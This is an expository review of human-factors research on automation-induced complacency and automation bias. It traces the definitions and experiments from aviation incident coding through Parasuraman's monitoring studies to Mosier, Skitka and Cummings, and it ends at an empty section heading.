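# Automation-induced complacency and automation bias: what each means and whether they are one problem

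## Monitoring a machine and taking its advice: the basic terms

Automation-induced complacency and automation bias are terms for ways people can go wrong when they depend on automated systems. Both come from human-factors research, which studies how people work with technical systems. Automation-induced complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Automation bias means relying on an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Researchers have applied the terms to pilots, clinicians who read mammograms and, more recently, people who oversee AI systems. They disagree about whether the terms describe one problem or two.

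A car navigation aid can illustrate both failures. Suppose a driver is crossing a city she does not know. The aid announces each turn, and for twenty minutes every instruction is right. Then it loses the satellite signal near a motorway exit and stays silent. She drives past the exit, although the sign over the road names the town she is going to. The signal returns, the aid computes a new route, and a few streets later it directs her left into a street that the city made one-way last month. She turns left despite the no-entry sign at the corner.

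Real drivers have done much the same. Slate's *It Wasn't Me, Officer, It Was My GPS* (2010) describes a salesman who followed an instruction to turn and got his rental car stuck on commuter train tracks, and many British motorists who drove past road-closed signs into a flooded ford. *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance* (Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes, 2014) recounts that Apple Maps once routed drivers at Fairbanks International Airport in Alaska along the main runway. So many people followed the route, despite several signs and a gate, that the airport had to barricade the access road. These stories can't show how often drivers follow bad instructions, because drivers who ignore them don't make the news.

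### Supervising and being advised

The driver is doing two jobs at once, and each has its own research tradition. One is supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define as the human work of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. In the strict form, a computer senses the world through its own instruments and acts on it through its own machinery, while a person starts it, watches, and intervenes occasionally. A pilot with the autopilot engaged fits this exactly, but the driver fits it only in part because she steers the car herself. She does supervise the aid's navigation, since she enters the destination and can overrule the route, while the aid fixes her position and recalculates without her.

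For a driver who is steering, a navigation aid is a decision aid, meaning a system that alerts a person to a problem or recommends what to conclude or do. An alert, such as a chime when she exceeds the speed limit, draws her attention to something but leaves the response to her. A recommendation, such as "turn left", specifies the response. In practice, people can treat an alert as a recommendation. Breast-screening software marks areas of a mammogram that deserve a look, and its designers meant the marks only as alerts. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) point out in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that a clinician who had decided to recall a patient might drop the plan on finding no mark. The procedure forbids this because it would mean treating the missing mark as a diagnosis.

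A machine's level of automation is how much of the work it takes over. The idea goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's work on remotely operated underwater vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) sets out a ten-step scale from no help to full autonomy. For our driver, a paper map would be at the bottom. An aid that lists three possible routes is a little higher, one that speaks a single instruction is higher again, and a car that makes the turn unless she objects is well up the scale. As the level rises, she decides less and watches more.

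That shift explains why complacency came out of research on monitoring. Once the autopilot flies the aircraft, the crew's remaining task is to notice when it stops flying properly. The crew has little to decide and, on most days, nothing to do, so the human failure that investigators could see was that crews monitored the automation too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a maritime case in which the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground.

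The term "automation bias" came from research on decisions. Alberdi and colleagues recount that the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her co-workers introduced it after watching pilots in a simulated flight. In *Automation*, a report for NASA on a series of follow-up experiments, Mosier's collaborator Linda Skitka likens dependence on an aid to the other heuristics people use to make decisions, mental shortcuts that usually work well but sometimes produce errors. Researchers in that tradition usually call a systematic error of judgement a "bias", which explains the name. Decisions also give researchers evidence that uneventful watching does not, because they can compare the choice a person made with what the other instruments showed at the time.

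### Errors of omission and commission

Skitka divides the errors that automation bias can produce into two types. An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A commission error happens when a person follows an automated directive or warning without verifying it against other available information, or even though other information contradicts it. The driver's missed exit is an omission error and her left turn is a commission error. She could have checked the road signs both times.

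Skitka tested whether an aid causes omissions or whether people would miss the same things without one. Eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Skitka warned this group that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt six times and a wrong instruction another six times.

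The aided participants missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those who had never had an aid missed 0.18. These figures are directly comparable because both groups faced identical events and any button press, right or wrong, counted as noticing. Aided participants also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of them obeyed all six, and only one person obeyed none. This result has no unaided comparison because people without an aid received no instructions to obey.

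Skitka used "automation bias" for both omission and commission errors, rather than reserving it for commissions and calling omissions complacency. The distinction between omissions and commissions also doesn't match the one between monitoring and deciding, since a missed exit is both a failure to monitor and a decision to drive on. Alberdi and colleagues borrow a further distinction from the researcher Joachim Meyer, between "compliance", which is acting because a warning sounded, and "reliance", which is doing nothing because no warning sounded. Undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. Most of the literature uses "reliance" more broadly, for depending on the automation in either way.

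Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper supplied much of the field's vocabulary, use the broad sense. They define misuse of automation as overreliance on it, "which can result in failures of monitoring or decision biases", so both of the driver's mistakes count as misuse. Disuse is the opposite, the neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people left working with the automation.

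### Trust, attention, checking and error

An observer could judge whether the driver is over-reliant by measuring her attitude (what she thinks of the aid), her attention (what she has taken in), her behaviour (whether she checks the aid) or the outcome (how many wrong turns she makes). Disputes about complacency and automation bias often come from treating one of these measures as if it were another.

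Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and people act on those intentions only as far as circumstances allow. A driver may distrust her navigation aid and follow it anyway because traffic leaves her no time to look for signs.

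Experiments offer some support for keeping the two apart. Skitka's aid gave the expected prompt 94% of the time, but its users estimated about 81%. They were just as pessimistic about the accuracy of its instructions, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. They gave these estimates after the session, when they had already seen the aid fail, so they may have rated it more highly while they were flying. Kennedy and colleagues asked 41 students to make the same run twice in an ambulance simulator, telling them before one run that the navigation aid was 75% reliable and before the other that it was 95% reliable. The stated figure made no significant difference to speed, distance, time or success. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the students had studied the route for twelve minutes beforehand and had less need of the aid.

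Attention is harder to observe than either trust or behaviour. In *Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Driving Task* (Kennedy, 2012), 76 people followed spoken directions through a simulated town. The last direction was to turn left at a junction with a clear "no left turn" sign, and 59 people failed to detect the sign. Kennedy treated this as inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view. In a later simulator study by Kennedy and Bliss, a navigation aid gave five correct instructions and then an instruction to turn left illegally. 79.5% of drivers made the turn, and 72.7% of those said they did so because of the device.

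These very similar wrong turns can be explained in two ways. The driver may never have taken in the sign, or she may have seen it but given it too little weight because she assumed the aid had better information. Asking her afterwards does not help much, since "because the device told me to" is a truthful answer in both cases. Tracking her eyes would not settle the question either, because people can look straight at a sign without taking in what it says. It would at least show whether she had tried to check, which is the behaviour most definitions of complacency focus on.

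The outcome is the easiest thing to record, but it is the least informative about the rest. If the driver had already stopped reading signs during the twenty minutes before she missed the exit, a passenger who noted only her turns could not have told, because the aid was right at every junction until then. Her lapse would have been the same throughout, but it affected her route only when the aid was wrong.

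A driver who follows a good aid and never reads a sign can go a long time without an error. If the aid is right at 99 junctions in 100 and its failures are independent, the driver has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of passing fifty junctions without one. In Skitka's study, a participant who did whatever the aid announced and never checked the gauges or the map would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. That total is almost the same as the actual average with the aid (88.67) and higher than the average without it (83.68).

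An error also doesn't prove that anyone stopped checking. Alberdi and colleagues studied clinicians who used the mammogram software and found that it increased some clinicians' errors on some cases. This could happen even when clinicians openly said they mistrusted the tool. One explanation they offer is that examining and dismissing false prompts leaves less time to search the rest of the image. Similarly, a driver might miss her exit because she is busy working out why the aid keeps chiming. She has made an omission error while using an automated aid, but not because she relied on its silence.

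### The question

Skitka compared people with and without an aid and concluded, in the abstract of *Automation*, that automation bias "is not the result of a general tendency toward complacency". Because her comparison group had no automation, this rules out only ordinary carelessness, the kind people would show on any dull task. It doesn't separate automation bias from automation-induced complacency, which would also be expected to cause extra misses only when an aid is present. The driver's missed exit fits both terms, because she checked too little and relied on the aid's silence instead of looking.

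There may be one failure here with two names. In that case, the driver stopped checking, and whether she missed an exit or entered a one-way street depended only on how the aid went wrong. Or there may be two failures with one cause. For example, her attention may have drifted away from the signs during twenty minutes of correct instructions, so she missed the exit when the aid was silent and took a wrong turn when it gave a bad instruction. Or there may be two unrelated failures that occurred on the same trip. A driver could then be prone to either one alone. She might read every sign and still follow an instruction that contradicts them, or she might never follow such an instruction but forget to look for signs when the aid is silent.

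## Complacency: from an aviation incident code to a laboratory measure, 1976 to 1996

"Complacency" is the older of the two terms, and in aviation it began as a complaint about attitude. A US naval safety magazine, Approach (2008), reprinted an item from its July 1955 issue that offered a remedy for "over-complacency on the part of flight crews". Researchers took nearly four more decades to develop a way to measure complacency. They left out most of the word's ordinary meaning, which makes it harder to say how complacency differs from automation bias.

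### Self-satisfaction and low suspicion

The best-known early definition of complacency comes from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began collecting confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers in April 1976. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) traces the definition to the system's coding manual, in which Charles Billings, John Lauber and colleagues described complacency as self-satisfaction that "may result in non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption ...".

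Later papers usually credit these words to another document, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (1976), by Billings, Lauber and colleagues, but the word "complacency" does not appear in it. The document covers the system's first three months, when 1,464 reports came in, and explains how analysts summarised and classified them. Billings and colleagues also warn that growing automation had brought human-factors problems "whose potential for causing serious system problems may not be fully understood". The definition, though, was a label for sorting incidents and did not come from an experiment.

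The definition combines a state of mind (self-satisfaction), an unjustified belief (that the system is fine) and a behaviour (non-vigilance). Because self-satisfaction only "may" lead to non-vigilance, an analyst who read the definition literally could call a crew complacent even if they had watched their instruments carefully throughout the flight.

In practice, analysts could establish what a crew did but had to guess why. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 people. The crew had not used the taxi checklist to confirm that the flaps and slats on the wings were extended, and the warning system that should have alerted them was not working. Prinzel, drawing on later work by Billings, attributes the accident partly to the crew's complacent reliance on automation. That may be right, but a crew that skipped the checklist because something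 interrupted them would have left much the same evidence.

The other famous phrase comes from a talk that Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher, gave at a corporate aviation safety seminar in Denver in 1981. The talk's title asked whether "complacency" was a useful term for air safety. Wiener defined it as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". Doctors use "index of suspicion" for how readily they consider that a patient might have a particular disease, so a complacent pilot, in this sense, hardly considers that the system could be failing. This definition is narrower than NASA's because it leaves out both the self-satisfaction and the behaviour.

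Wiener noticed how often the word "complacency" appeared in incident reports and accident analyses, and called for research on it to help develop countermeasures. AviationPros' *Only the Paranoid Survive* also credits him with a "complacency paradox": experience, training and knowledge contribute to complacency, although they ought to prevent accidents. If that is true, more training is not an obvious cure, but testing the idea required a way to tell who was complacent.

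Raja Parasuraman did more than any other psychologist to supply a measure of complacency. He and his co-workers quoted the phrases "non-vigilance" and "a low index of suspicion", which are often credited to him, but measured something else. They published their measurements in 1993, and until then writers used the term "complacency" loosely. As late as January 1992, a bulletin from the Flight Safety Foundation (1992) suggested that wider seats and quieter cockpits made complacency more likely.

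### Two experiments with radar screens

Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone of the US Federal Aviation Administration made two early attempts to produce complacency in a laboratory. In the first, reported in *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists* (1982), they took complacency to be a feeling of well-being or security that a smoothly running system induces. They expected it to make people slower to detect problems.

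Sixteen experienced controllers watched a simulated radar screen for two hours, looking for aircraft whose altitude had strayed outside set limits. Half of them corrected each deviation with a light pen. The others pressed a button when they saw one and left the computer to correct it, with instructions to step in if it had not done so within a minute. The computer always corrected the deviation in time. The second group was a little slower to spot deviations, but the difference was well within what chance could produce, and one controller in each group missed a single deviation.

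Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the set-up had failed to make anyone complacent, or that trained controllers could stay attentive anyway. A simpler problem with the design is that the computer took over only the correcting, and both groups still had to find every deviation themselves. Even a controller who trusted the computer completely would have had no reason to watch the screen less.

Thackray and Touchstone fixed this in their second attempt, *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), by giving the automation most of the searching as well. Forty students with no air traffic training each monitored sixteen aircraft for two hours. The hard part was noticing when two aircraft on the same flight path were at the same altitude, which required repeatedly comparing altitudes. Twenty of the students had an aid that announced these pairs. The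 aid missed two genuine conflicts for each of them, one during the first half-hour and one near the end. These students knew that the aid would miss a few conflicts and that catching those was an important part of their job.

Thackray and Touchstone predicted that students with the aid would be slower to find the conflicts it missed, would overlook more of them, and would get worse as the session went on. Most of this did not happen. The aided students found 35 of the 40 conflicts the aid missed, and the unaided students found 36 of the same 40. The only significant difference was in the time taken to find the first one, which averaged 28.2 seconds with the aid and 14.1 without. For the second, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds.

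People usually describe this as a failed test, which is accurate for detection rates, but the response times for the first conflict give some evidence of complacency. Students with the aid took twice as long to find it, and a few took much longer than the rest, as one would expect if some had stopped looking. Later researchers count delayed responses as a sign of complacency. Prinzel correctly notes that the aided students were faster at the second failure, but they were faster by only about two seconds, and the gap closed mainly because the unaided students had slowed down.

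Thackray and Touchstone thought the instructions might explain the lack of an effect on detection, because students who saw themselves as the backup had a reason to stay alert. According to Prinzel, Parasuraman's group attributed the result to the relatively short session and to the students having only one monitoring task. The session length seems a weak explanation, because the session lasted two hours and Parasuraman's own experiments later found an effect within about twenty minutes.

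The single task is a better one because a student who stopped comparing altitudes had no other work to spend the time on. The students also had to watch for faulty altitude readings, which appeared as three Xs in place of the altitude figures and which the aid never announced. Anyone looking for Xs would have kept scanning the numbers needed to spot conflicts. Both groups found the Xs equally fast, so the aid had relieved the students of very little looking.

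### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave people other work to do while they supervised automation. Forty people took part across two experiments, using a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main condition, they did three tasks at once for four half-hour sessions. They kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand, and they supervised software that watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the software missed.

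Reliability here meant the share of malfunctions that the software dealt with. Prinzel gives the two levels as 87.5% (14 of every 16) and 56.25% (9 of every 16). The software stayed at the high level for one group and at the low level for another. For a third group, it switched between the two every ten minutes.

People whose software had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose software varied in reliability. The difference emerged after about twenty minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people detected nearly all the failures whether reliability was constant or variable, so the failures were easy enough to see when people had no other work.

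Wiener's call for research had lacked a way to produce and measure complacency. Experimenters could now make it appear or disappear by changing the workload or the software's behaviour, and could score it by counting the failures people missed, without having to ask them how satisfied or suspicious they felt.

Prinzel reports that people did equally badly with software that was always good and with software that was always poor. This doesn't fit especially well with the usual account of complacency, in which excellent automation lulls people into a false sense of security. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, summarise the same experiment as showing most complacency with high and constant reliability, which gives the level of reliability a role it did not have. Average reliability can't explain the results either. The changeable software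 averaged about 72%, between the other two, and its users did far better than either of the other groups.

It is odd that anyone would be complacent about software that misses seven out of sixteen malfunctions. People may have thought the software was better than it was, because those who miss most of the failures don't find out how many there are. Or they may have known how poor it was and given up on the third task so they could do the other two properly. The first explanation would be a false belief of the kind NASA's definition describes. The second would be a decision about priorities, perhaps a reasonable one, but a count of missed failures can't distinguish it from the first.

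Parasuraman's group favoured something closer to the first explanation. They borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", which means forming an impression of something when there is no reason to think hard about it and then not revising it. Twenty minutes of consistent behaviour from the software confirms a person's first impression, whereas changes in reliability every ten minutes give them repeated reasons to reconsider it. This accounts for the benefit of variable reliability, but explaining why the effect vanished when monitoring was the only task also requires competition for attention.

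Prinzel describes a 1997 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, in case people had been missing failures because the gauges were at the edge of their view. People still monitored poorly when the software was reliable 87.5% of the time, and still did better when its reliability varied. Merritt and colleagues cite another experiment, in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than with no automation. The evidence on how much the level of reliability matters is therefore mixed. The comparison with manual monitoring is more useful, because it shows that people missed failures they would otherwise have caught. Later studies of eye movements found that people who missed failures had also looked less at the automated display.

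### A single failure

Even the more reliable software in these experiments failed on one malfunction in eight. Real autopilots and navigation systems fail far less often, which should, if anything, make complacency worse. Molloy and Parasuraman tested this in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) by having the automation fail only once. People were more likely to miss the failure when they also had manual tasks to do, and when it came late in a session rather than early.

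A single failure is more realistic, but it reveals little about how well an individual monitors. Each person either catches it or doesn't, and someone who happened to glance at the right gauge at the right moment gets the same result as someone who checked it every few seconds. The 1993 design gave a much better estimate of each person's monitoring, but its automation failed more often than any airline would accept.

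The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is the standard example of a single failure outside the laboratory. Within about an hour of the ship leaving Bermuda for Boston in June 1995, the cable to its satellite-positioning antenna came loose. The receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its heading and speed, without accounting for wind or current, and the autopilot steered by these estimates. The display gave only a small indication of the change. About 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, some 17 miles off course. The US National Transportation Safety Board put much of the blame on the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system.

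The officers regularly plotted the positions that the receiver gave them, so they were not obviously neglecting their watch. But they failed to compare those positions with the ship's separate radio-navigation system, which would have exposed the error. On the last evening, an officer who had not seen an expected buoy told the master that he had. "Non-vigilance" seems a poor description of this, because the officers were looking often enough, but mostly at the output of the device that had failed, and at least one sign that something was wrong did not change what they did. One could just as easily classify the accident as automation bias.

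The ship's officers were professionals, unlike students in a laboratory. Thackray and Touchstone had wondered whether training and experience might protect controllers from complacency. Later work suggests that they don't protect people enough, if at all. Merritt and colleagues cite studies that found complacency in experts as well as novices. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the field, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reach the same conclusion and add that simple practice does not remove the effect. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which pilots could choose whether to let an automated system do a task for them. A third of them kept using it throughout a period when it was visibly failing. This differs from failing to monitor, since the pilots could have switched the system off, but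 it gives little support to the idea that professionals are immune.

### Who is prone to it?

In the 1993 experiments, some people caught many more failures than others under the same conditions. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman proposed that people differ in "complacency potential", a general tendency to monitor automation poorly, as distinct from doing so on a particular occasion. A test of this tendency would be useful to employers in aviation or medicine.

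People completing their questionnaire, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, rate how far they agree with statements about everyday machines. Gawron reports that it had 20 items, and that 139 undergraduates completed the original version and a further 175 gave similar results. Merritt and colleagues count 16 items, of which they could find only 12 in print. One item is about whether people save time by using a cash machine instead of a bank teller, and another is about whether the respondent feels safer depositing money at the machine.

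The scale's questions are about trust and convenience, and hardly about checking. Someone can think that cash machines save time and still count the notes, so it is not very surprising that scores were only modestly related to what people did. Among people who scored high on the scale, higher scores went with poorer detection of automation failures (r = -.42), accounting for about 18% of the variation in detection. The scale predicted little for everyone else, which makes it a doubtful tool for selecting operators.

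Prinzel and colleagues used the scale in 2001 with 40 undergraduates, who monitored an automated system while tracking a target and managing fuel by hand. According to Gawron, people who scored above the median did worse at monitoring, as expected, but they also did worse at the manual tracking task. If complacency means neglecting the automated task to concentrate on the others, they should have tracked at least as well as the low scorers. Their scores also correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (r = .60) and even more strongly with a questionnaire on everyday lapses such as failing to notice signposts (r = .71). The scale seems to have partly measured general inattentiveness, which affects people whether or not they are relying on automation.

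Self-confidence may also affect complacency. In the 2002 study, Prinzel concluded that people who were confident in their monitoring were less prone to complacency, but that the same confidence limited their use of automation to manage their workload.

Merritt and colleagues wanted to replace the old scale, partly because some of its items mentioned technologies such as video recorders and card catalogues, but mainly because the concept of complacency had changed. They wrote ten new items about handling automation under a heavy workload and gave them to an online sample, keeping 475 people after screening out careless answers. The items fell into two groups, one about using automation to ease a workload and the other about monitoring it. The workload items correlated moderately with the old scale but the monitoring items did not, which supports the suspicion that the old scale did not measure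 monitoring.

To test whether the new items predicted anything, Merritt's team described situations in which a busy person has an automated system to watch, and asked respondents how often they would check it. Only the monitoring items were significantly related to this hypothetical complacency, with a correlation of -0.42. By coincidence, the 1993 work reported the same figure, but for the correlation between questionnaire scores and failures that people actually missed. Merritt's figure relates people's views on monitoring to their predictions of what they would do, and one would expect those to agree fairly well even if neither had much to do with their behaviour in a cockpit. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that tracking people's eyes while they monitor a real system would give stronger evidence.

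### The working definition of 2010

By the time Parasuraman and Manzey wrote their 2010 review, researchers had used "complacency" for a feeling, a belief, a personality trait and a detection score. The two reviewers settled on three features the definitions shared, which Merritt and colleagues later adopted: a person is monitoring an automated system, they check it less often than some optimal or normative standard requires, and their performance suffers because they miss something or respond to it too late.

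The second condition was the main improvement on the 1993 work, and it answered critics who had demanded a normative rate of checking. Merritt and colleagues object that the third condition is somewhat circular, because it allows complacency to be inferred only when an error has occurred, and the error is what complacency is supposed to explain. The third condition also makes complacency depend partly on luck, since a driver who has stopped reading road signs would count as complacent only once her navigation aid had failed.

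This definition no longer includes "self-satisfaction" or a "low index of suspicion". Low suspicion, now usually called trust, is instead treated as one possible cause of poor monitoring. Merritt and colleagues cite evidence that people who trust a system more tend to monitor it less effectively, but note that a heavy workload can also draw operators' attention away from a system they do not trust. The 2010 definition can therefore cover a deeply suspicious controller with too much to do but not a self-satisfied one who checks everything on schedule, whereas Wiener would presumably have classified them the other way round.

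Defining complacency without reference to a state of mind also removed a boundary between it and automation bias. Merritt's team include errors of commission among the results of complacency, along with missed problems and slow responses. A pilot who checks too little and then obeys a false warning would count as complacent on this view. Mosier and Skitka had been calling the same mistake automation bias since the 1990s.

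## Automation bias: from cockpit errors to Cummings's definition, 1992 to 2004

The research behind the term "automation bias" started with checklists, which airline crews use for routine procedures and emergencies. By the early 1990s, engineers were developing electronic versions that could track skipped items or sense the state of the aircraft. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared two of these systems with the paper checklist in a simulation involving an engine shutdown.

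*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and that 75% of them did so although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Only 25% of those with a paper checklist made the same error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same percentages but counts crews, not pilots, in the automated condition. If crews are the right unit, the result rests on fewer decisions than a count of pilots would suggest, because two pilots in one cockpit shut down an engine together.

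Mosier and her co-workers linked these errors to how little information crews gathered. An electronic checklist encouraged crews to rely on what it showed about the aircraft instead of checking the aircraft's own systems. Asking crews to carry out the steps from memory also discouraged them from gathering information, even though this involved no new machine, so the finding is partly about routine. It is also about crews not looking for information, which is close to what Parasuraman's group called complacency a year later.

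### Seeking and processing

In 1996 Mosier and Skitka defined automation bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a pilot might assume that the computer would report any fire. The pilot might then never check the engine temperature, which is a failure of seeking, or might check it without working out what the reading implies, which is a failure of processing.

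It is less clear whether automation bias is a kind of error or the decision process that leads to it. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues repeated the phrase in *Automation Bias* (1998), they applied the term to the omission and commission errors that result from the replacement. Mosier's *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009) applies it to the flawed decision process itself. Under the 1998 wording, a pilot who accepts whatever the computer displays isn't biased until the computer is wrong. Merritt and colleagues found much the same weakness in the 2010 definition of complacency. The 2009 wording avoids this problem, but a decision process is harder to observe than an error.

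Aviation Today interviewed Skitka and set out her group's suggestions for why trained people do this. People like to save effort, and there seems little point in scanning gauges if the computer will alert them to anything important. They tend to treat a computer as an authority, partly because they think it is smarter than they are. They may also share responsibility with it as they would with a colleague. People cheer less loudly in a group than alone, an effect psychologists call social loafing, and a pilot might likewise monitor less when a computer is monitoring too.

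Saving effort and sharing responsibility would both lead a person to check the computer's output less. Only deference to authority readily explains why someone would check it, notice a contradiction, and still follow the computer.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

In the 1998 study, pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have screens in place of most dials, made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The automation failed several times without an alert, and the pilots missed about 55% of these failures.

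The experimenters also reminded the pilots that five indicators besides the central alerting system would show an engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system falsely reported a fire, and the other indicators did not support it. Nearly every pilot shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their actions contradicted their own stated judgment, even though shutting down a healthy engine may be a lesser evil than ignoring a burning one.

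About 67% of the pilots remembered seeing supporting signs of fire that had never appeared. Mosier calls this "phantom memory" and thinks experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots tend to see what they expect to see. A pilot who believed there was a confirming sign was not knowingly siding with the computer against the evidence. Some pilots may have glanced at the displays and seen what they expected, while others may never have looked and filled in the missing details later, when they had to explain themselves. We can't tell which happened from the pilots' accounts, because those accounts rely on the same faulty memories.

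Mosier and colleagues also tested whether holding pilots accountable for their performance would make them check more, and found no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whether or not it had been imposed, did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only when they reanalysed the data, and conscientious pilots might both feel accountable and check more without one causing the other. Mosier's later suggestion that accountability encourages more analytical thinking is stronger than this result supports. Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) describes a more favourable result from an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. People who had to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights made fewer errors of both omission and commission.

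### What the student experiments add

All the pilots in the 1998 study had automation, so the study could not show how many of the failures they would have missed without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that made this comparison with 80 students. Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without one missed 3%. The aided students also followed about 65% of the aid's wrong instructions.

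Cummings overstates this last result. She correctly reports that 39 of the 40 aided participants made commission errors, meaning that they followed at least one incorrect instruction, but she also writes that they "almost always" followed such instructions. About a quarter followed no more than two of the six.

The students' answers to a questionnaire give some evidence about the proposed causes, though it is not clear-cut. Skitka did not find that the aided students thought the session easier than the unaided students did, or that they kept their aircraft on target better. One would expect one or the other if they had stopped checking the gauges to save effort. The idea that they shared responsibility with the aid has more support. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of its wrong instructions (r = .66) and missed more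 of the unannounced events (r = .44). However, they filled in the questionnaire after the session, so some may have been explaining errors they already suspected they had made.

Trust seems to have mattered too, with students who trusted the aid more making more errors. Skitka writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the picture somewhat contradictory, but her figures appear to show the opposite. Errors correlated negatively with students' estimates of how often the aid failed (r = -.44 between estimated wrong instructions and wrong instructions obeyed), so students who thought it failed more often made fewer errors, as one would expect.

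People can also share responsibility with a human colleague, and Skitka's next experiment tested whether a second crew member would help. She had 144 students fly the simulation, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. The pairs did no better than the individuals on either kind of error. However, the co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to work on and may not have had much attention to spare.

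Skitka varied the training and the display in the same experiment. Some students were taught that people over-rely on such aids and what two kinds of error this leads to. They obeyed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training, but made no fewer omission errors. Telling students that they must verify had no effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions.

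If omissions and commissions both came from one habit of not checking, the explanation should have reduced both. It did not, which is some evidence that they have partly different causes. The evidence is not strong, because a person has an occasion to remember the training when a wrong instruction appears on the screen, but not when the aid stays silent.

### Cummings's two verbs

Engineers designing decision aids for people under time pressure adopted the term "automation bias" from psychology. Mary Cummings, an engineer particularly interested in military systems, gave one of its best-known definitions in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). As Jovchevski and colleagues quote her, automation bias occurs when a decision maker "disregards or does not search for contradictory information" in light of a computer's solution that they have accepted as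 correct. When Cummings repeated the definition in 2006, she credited it to Mosier and Skitka and to Parasuraman and Riley, so she evidently did not mean to change the concept.

Cummings's definition covers both failing to search for contradictory information and disregarding it, which are different failures. Suppose a navigation aid tells a driver to turn left into a one-way street. If she turns without looking for a sign, she has failed to search. She has checked less than she should, and a passenger would have no basis for calling this automation bias rather than complacency. If she reads the no-entry sign and turns anyway, because she supposes the aid has newer information, she has disregarded the sign. Complacency is a poor name for this second failure, because she did check but gave too little weight to what she found.

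"Disregards" is ambiguous, since the driver might also look at the sign without taking it in. This differs from both failing to search and deciding to trust the aid over the evidence, and some of the pilots with phantom memories may have done it. Later researchers split commission errors by cause along these lines, but Cummings's definition covers all of them with "or".

Jovchevski and colleagues turn the "or" in Cummings's definition into a formal distinction between two kinds of automation bias. The bias is "weak" when a person does not try to verify the automated cue, and "strong" when a person attends to contradictory evidence but follows the cue anyway. They accept that the weak kind overlaps with complacency. The distinction matters in practice because making pilots open a second display before they act should help those who would not have looked, but will do little for a pilot who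 looks and still believes the computer.

The early cockpit experiments mostly recorded what people did, so they don't show how often people noticed contradictory information and disregarded it. Mosier describes a 2007 study that gives some reason to think pilots seldom do this. When indicators conflicted, pilots took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information, and double-checked more often. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information, and made less accurate diagnoses, which looks much more like a failure to search than a decision to disregard what they found. However, the study examined conflicts between indicators, and pilots might behave differently when an indicator conflicts with an explicit recommendation.

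The rest of Cummings's definition narrows the term by requiring that a computer generated a solution and a person accepted it. Omission errors, which make up half of Mosier and Skitka's concept, involve an aid that stays silent about a problem. They fit Cummings's definition only if that silence counts as the computer's answer that all is well.

### Wrong advice under time pressure

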